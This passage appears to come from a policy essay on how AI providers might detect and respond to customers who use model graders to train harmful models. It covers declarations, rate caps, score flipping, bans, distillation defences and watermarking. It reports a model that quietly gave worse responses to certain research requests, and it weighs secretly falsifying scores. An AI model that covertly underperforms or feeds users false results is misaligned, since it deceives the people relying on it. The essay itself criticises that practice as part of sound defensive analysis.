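Providers could ask customers who grade a lot of hazardous material what the scores are for. Such a declaration is hypothetical, since no one seems to have publicly proposed one, but it has partial precedents. OpenAI's business verification covers intended use, and its new policies require advance approval for uses related to national security and law enforcement, according to Infobae. The i2Coalition, an industry group, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that cloud companies should be able to rely on customers' certifications about AI models when deciding which transactions to report.

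The declaration could be short. A customer whose requests included, for example, more than 1,000 distinct hazardous answers in a month would state:

- whether the scores will train a model, and if so which one;
- what behaviour or skill the training should increase or reduce;
- who is responsible for the work, and which institution can confirm it;
- roughly how many answers the customer will send, and for how long.

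The declaration would catch almost nobody unless the provider checked the answers, because a dishonest customer would write whatever an honest one would. Cato predicts that any KYC system for AI will "filter for candor, more so than criminality".

Most of that value would probably come from clearing legitimate customers. Suppose 200 of a provider's customers use its models to grade large amounts of hazardous text, and five of them are training harmful models. Reviewers who investigated all 200 would find one misuser for every 40 customers. Now suppose the provider contacts the institutions that customers name, and this clears 180 of the 195 legitimate customers and one misuser who lied convincingly. Reviewers then have 19 customers left to investigate, and four of them, or 21%, are misusers.

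Confirming 200 declarations at two hours each would take 400 hours. Confirming one from each of the 5,000 customers who do a lot of grading would take 10,000 hours, and from each of the 500,000 API customers, a million. The provider therefore needs a classifier to pick out the hazardous grading first, so the declaration would miss training that uses innocent-looking questions and criteria.

The provider could also compare the declaration with later traffic. If a customer claims to be testing a finished model but the scores rise steadily across thousands of questions, the declaration is probably false.

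The comparison could show which way the training is going, which a single request can't. If a customer says they are training a model to refuse, but its refusal scores keep falling, either the training is failing badly or they are training it to comply.

A false declaration would also be easier to act on than a suspicion about purpose. The provider might never learn what the trained model was for, but it could show that the customer had declared an evaluation and then trained a model. This resembles the law against structuring, which makes it an offence to split up cash transactions to avoid a reporting requirement. The contract would have to make a materially false declaration a breach, and the provider would have to let customers correct honest mistakes, since research plans often change.

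The declaration and the traffic together would not be enough to decide some cases. An accurate declaration for Khursheed and colleagues' experiment with Claude would have described safety research that deliberately made a model less safe, and the traffic would have matched that description. A dishonest trainer could send the same declaration and the same traffic. To tell the two apart, the provider would have to find out whether a real research group was responsible and how it would keep the trained model from spreading.

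The declaration would be weakest against someone collecting judgments for a local reward model. They could honestly say that they were labelling data and name a harmless use for it. Their traffic would show no trend that contradicted this, and they could choose a different use after the last request.

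## What a provider can do once it suspects a customer

An alarm alone justifies very little. In the earlier example, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% still flagged 25 legitimate customers for every real misuser. Any automatic response would mostly affect legitimate customers, so the provider has to weigh the harm to them against how much the response would hinder a misuser.

### Asking questions and slowing the account

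The mildest response is to ask the customer what the scores are for. A legitimate customer might spend an hour writing an answer, or longer if the work is confidential and a lawyer has to approve the reply. If the API key was stolen, the question may alert its owner to the theft. But it also warns a guilty customer, who can lie or take the work elsewhere.

The provider can slow the account while it waits for an answer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that what a distilled model can do depends partly on how many outputs the trainer obtains, and the same should be true of scores. If the provider capped a suspected account at 1,000 grading requests a day, a small run of 24,000 scores would take 24 days and a large run of 640,000 would take 21 months. The trainer would get at most 7,000 scores during a week-long review of the account. The cap would not stop someone who needs only 500 labelled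 answers for a local grader.

A mistaken cap hurts large businesses most. A company that sends 1.16 million grading requests a month would lose about 97% of its quality checks until the provider lifted the cap. But it would notice at once, and the provider could restore its access the same day. A small customer with no contact at the provider might wait much longer.

### Refusing some of the grading

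A provider can also refuse to grade hazardous material and leave the rest of the account alone. This barely affects a product team, but a safety researcher may lose the scores that matter. Missing scores can also go unnoticed in an average, as Menezes and colleagues discovered with their Portuguese test. If the provider clearly labels each refusal, the researcher can at least have another model grade those answers.

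A provider can also send the request to a weaker model, which is gentler than refusing it. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, requests on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity fell back to the older Opus 4.8, and Anthropic changed its billing so that customers would not pay token costs in most of these cases. This works well for someone who wants a question answered, but less well for grading. An evaluator ends up with scores from two graders that may differ in strictness, while a trainer who only wants to remove refusals still gets an adequate grader. Refusal makes more sense when the grading criteria themselves are hazardous.

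Anthropic now bills persistent abusers for blocked queries, according to The Tribune. At $0.007 a score, a small run that was blocked entirely would cost the trainer $168, so the charge would deter only much larger operations.

### Altering the scores

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend in their September advisory that AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the distillers gain less from the responses. When a model is used as a grader, the simplest way to do this would be to reverse some of its verdicts at random.

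Suppose the grader compares two answers, and the trainer records +1 if it prefers A and −1 if it prefers B. If A really is better and the provider flips a share $p$ of the verdicts, the average label falls from 1 to

$$(1-p)(+1) + p(-1) = 1 - 2p$$

The random variation in each label stays roughly the same size, and averaging $n$ labels reduces it only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The trainer therefore needs about $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many labels to learn as reliably as before. The table applies this to the earlier example of a one-off collection of 30,000 comparisons.

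| Verdicts flipped | Remaining signal | Labels needed | Cost of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 30,000 | $330 |
| 10% | 0.8 | About 47,000 (1.6 times) | $516 |
| 20% | 0.6 | About 83,000 (2.8 times) | $917 |
| 30% | 0.4 | About 188,000 (6.3 times) | $2,063 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 750,000 (25 times) | $8,250 |

This rule predicts a larger effect from flipped verdicts than the one used earlier to compare GPT-5.4 with Kimi K2.6, under which the number of training steps grows as $1/(1-2p)$. The earlier rule applies when each step averages over enough answers to remove most of the noise. Under it, flipping 30% of verdicts would make a run 2.5 times as long instead of requiring 6.3 times as many labels.

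Experiments with noisy rewards don't settle which rule is more accurate. One model in Gupta and Joshi's survey lost only about four points on a mathematics test when researchers reversed 40% of its rewards, far less damage than either rule predicts. Another collapsed at 30%, more damage than either predicts.

The spread may be partly because training sometimes brings out a skill the model already has. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The random rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so the model can't have learned mathematics from them. Random rewards mostly failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families.

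Noise might therefore do little to stop someone from removing a model's refusals, since the model may already have the knowledge it refuses to share. It should do more to stop a small group from teaching a model a specialised skill it lacks. That is a guess, because these experiments used mathematics problems with known answers, and none trained a model on altered judgments from a frontier grader.

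It is also hard for a provider to alter scores enough to matter without the customer noticing. The strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment agreed with a panel of frontier models on 92% of criteria. If the provider flipped 10% of its verdicts, agreement would fall to about 84%, close to the 83% that GPT-4o-mini achieved on the medical criteria. The customer might just think the grader was mediocre, but would need to spend only $186 more on the collection in the table. Flipping 30% would reduce agreement to 67%, which a customer paying for a frontier model would probably notice. The agencies warn that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An individual is less likely to have such checks.

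Consistent grading errors would damage a training run far more than random ones, as they did for the model whose checker gave credit for the word "python". A provider could ruin a run just as thoroughly by secretly rewarding an irrelevant trait, but if it had suspected the wrong customer, it would ruin a legitimate product.

Reversing every verdict could backfire, because the provider doesn't know whether the customer's program rewards or penalizes high scores. Khursheed and colleagues' program did both. If a safety researcher used harmfulness scores as penalties to make a model more cautious, reversed scores would train the model to comply with dangerous requests.

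### False scores and honesty

Even mild random noise can spoil a safety study. Suppose a researcher asks a grader whether each of many jailbreak attempts succeeded, and the true success rate is $q$. If the provider flips a share $p$ of the verdicts, the measured rate becomes

$$q' = q + p(1-2q)$$

If attacks truly succeed 2% of the time and 10% of verdicts are flipped, the researcher would measure a success rate of 11.6%. The model's developer might then spend months fixing a weakness that doesn't exist. The researcher may also publish the false scores unknowingly, whereas a researcher who loses access to a model can complain or use another one.

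Anthropic has already tried something similar. Fortune (2026) reported on a paragraph in the 319-page system card for Fable 5, the document that describes the model's safety testing, which said the model would quietly give worse responses to requests related to cutting-edge AI development. Fortune's account shows that the documentation mentioned the restriction, though not prominently, whereas Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says it didn't.

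Researchers objected within hours. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5 peggiorava le risposte senza avvisare, Anthropic si scusa* explains that the hidden safeguard also affected people evaluating the model, and that nobody could tell whether they were seeing the real Fable 5 or a deliberately worsened version. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

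According to Punto Informatico, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because invisible safeguards were quicker to introduce and less prone to false positives. WinBuzzer (2026) adds that visible ones may be easier to probe. These are real advantages. The agencies' advisory, published three months after Anthropic's apology, recommends much the same practice that the company had apologised for.

The best argument for secretly giving a suspected customer bad scores is that they will keep paying for them, whereas a banned customer would open another account. Banks face a similar problem, and US law forbids them to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report. But a bank that secretly reports a customer still shows them the correct balance, while a provider that alters scores charges for a measurement it knows is wrong.

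A provider might reserve false scores for accounts that a human reviewer has confirmed, but in the earlier example, 25 of the 43 confirmed accounts were legitimate. A warning in the terms of service that scores may be unreliable would not help those customers, who could not know that it applied to them. Evidence strong enough to justify deceiving a customer is normally strong enough to justify openly refusing them service.

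### Bans and reports to the authorities

A ban stops the grading on that account if it comes before the training run finishes. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, in many cases less than two hours after a campaign began. A ban after two hours would stop a run like *RubricEM*'s at about its sixth step, but would come too late for Liu and colleagues' much smaller runs, which finished in about an hour.

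A mistaken ban can shut down a product that depends on the model, or take away the grader a researcher needs to compare new results with old ones. Fast bans leave reviewers little time to catch such mistakes. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace rose significantly over the summer. Some of these actions may not be bans, but if OpenAI banned 10,000 accounts a week and 1% of the bans were mistakes, 100 legitimate customers would lose access each week. A provider can limit the damage by warning established customers before banning them and having a person decide appeals quickly.

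Bans may also move the problem to another provider. IBTimes UK relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's tighter defences pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot AI towards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. No public technical evidence supports the allegation, and neither Chinese company had confirmed it.

Reporting a customer to the authorities is the most serious response and the hardest to undo. A provider can restore a suspended account in minutes, but it can't withdraw what investigators have already learned about an innocent customer. The report may also expose confidential work. Unusual volume and rising scores seem far too weak a basis for a report. A much better basis would be a rubric that rewards a workable route to a weapon, from a customer who can't explain it. The provider would need to keep the questions and grading criteria past its usual deletion date.

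The existing channels for distillation may also be the wrong ones for harmful fine-tuning. CNAS describes adversarial distillation as extracting capabilities from American systems to develop models for a foreign adversary. An American training a model to help with a biological weapon doesn't fit that description, and the authorities would need to treat the case as a possible weapons offence rather than copying.

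### Why the late-2026 defences protect grades poorly

Providers have achieved their most impressive recent results by blocking a particular kind of output. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI announced its own results in November.

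| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: data harvested by distillers | 100% | About 1% to 10% |
| OpenAI: attacks that recover reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI: attacks that recover reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Both companies report their own measurements, Anthropic's from real campaigns and OpenAI's from internal tests with automated attackers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. That is a reduction of 90% to 99%, so it looks like the same result in different terms. If so, the "data harvested" is Claude's reasoning, and the figure doesn't measure grading. It also leaves out any extraction that Anthropic didn't detect.

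According to the Tribune, Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and restricts persistent abusers through bans, usage caps and bills for blocked queries. Anthropic says the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%.

A provider can close a hole in how customers' software handles encrypted reasoning. Tom's Hardware describes an August paper in which researchers gave a frontier model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledged the report, the same attacks no longer worked. OpenAI also added checks that hold back a reply as it streams if it might expose reasoning.

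A provider can withhold a model's reasoning and still return its answers, which makes the model harder to imitate. In an internal study, OpenAI trained copies of the same model on either material that users can normally see, such as final answers and summaries of the reasoning, or the exact reasoning. According to Asianet Newsable, models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, and the advantage persisted after further reinforcement learning.

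Even this defence burdens legitimate developers. Anthropic explains in its support pages that distillers could make Claude reveal its reasoning by altering earlier parts of a conversation, so developers whose software makes such alterations for innocent reasons have to change it. Until they do, they can have the system drop the affected reasoning, but this can significantly increase the number of tokens they pay for.

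A grade can't be protected in the same way, because it is what the customer is paying for. The provider could withhold only the extras, such as a written explanation or the probabilities behind a rating. It could also make the score less precise. If the grader returned only a pass (1) for scores of 6 or more and a fail (0) for the rest, the advantages of the four answers that scored 2, 5, 7 and 6 would change from −3, 0, +2 and +1 to −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5. Training would still favour the two best answers, but it would favour them equally. Customers who use the grader for legitimate evaluation would lose the same detail.

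Bans and usage caps carry over to grading without much change. A two-stage classifier might too, if the provider trained it on grading requests. But Anthropic's false positive rate is for a classifier that looks for attempts to extract hidden reasoning, which few legitimate customers have reason to make. Grading is an ordinary business activity, so a classifier that looked for it might flag more legitimate customers.

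### Whether a score can carry a mark

If a provider can't stop a run, it might still hope to recognise the resulting model later. Watermarking does this for text, and *SoK* (Dang, Lai et al., 2025) surveys the methods used for language models. One common method uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green ones. The provider can then test a suspect model's text for an excess of green tokens.

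If half the vocabulary is green and a text of $T$ tokens contains $g$ green ones, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

A 200-token text with 130 green tokens has a $z$ of about 4.2, which almost never happens by chance. A one-token score can't have a $z$ above 1, and half of all unwatermarked scores would reach 1.

Watermarking the grader's replies would not help much in detecting models trained on its scores, even if the replies were long. A model trained to imitate watermarked text can pick up the watermark, but a model trained on scores never learns to write the grader's replies. An abstract on the research site OpenTrain describes a method that rewrites a model's reasoning so that models trained on it are recognisable, with "essentially no false alarms". That method works because the reasoning is used as training text, whereas a score is not.

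The provider would therefore have to put the mark in the grader's choice of winning answers. When two answers were almost equally good, the grader could favour the one that said "for instance" over the one that said "for example". Khursheed and colleagues' cheese experiment suggests that a grader can teach a model a recognisable preference, although that preference was an explicit rule in the grading criteria. If the marked model chose the favoured phrase 60% of the time and other models chose it 50%, about 400 uses of either phrase would give a $z$ of 4. There appears to be no published test of such a mark, and a preference weak enough to be harmless might not survive training.

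Such a mark would also slightly alter the scores, which raises the same problem of honesty. If the provider marked every customer's scores, models from authorised training would carry the mark too, so finding it in a model would show only where the judgments came from. If the provider marked only suspects' scores, it would secretly tamper with the results of the legitimate customers among them.

Providers have been reluctant to use even ordinary watermarks. Dang and colleagues conclude that watermarks aren't ready for real use because they reduce the quality of models' output. They also report that OpenAI developed one for ChatGPT but decided not to introduce it, partly because users said they might use the service less. A provider also needs access to a model to test it for a watermark. It could test a model that a laboratory publishes or sells, but not one that an individual or small group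 keeps on its own machines.
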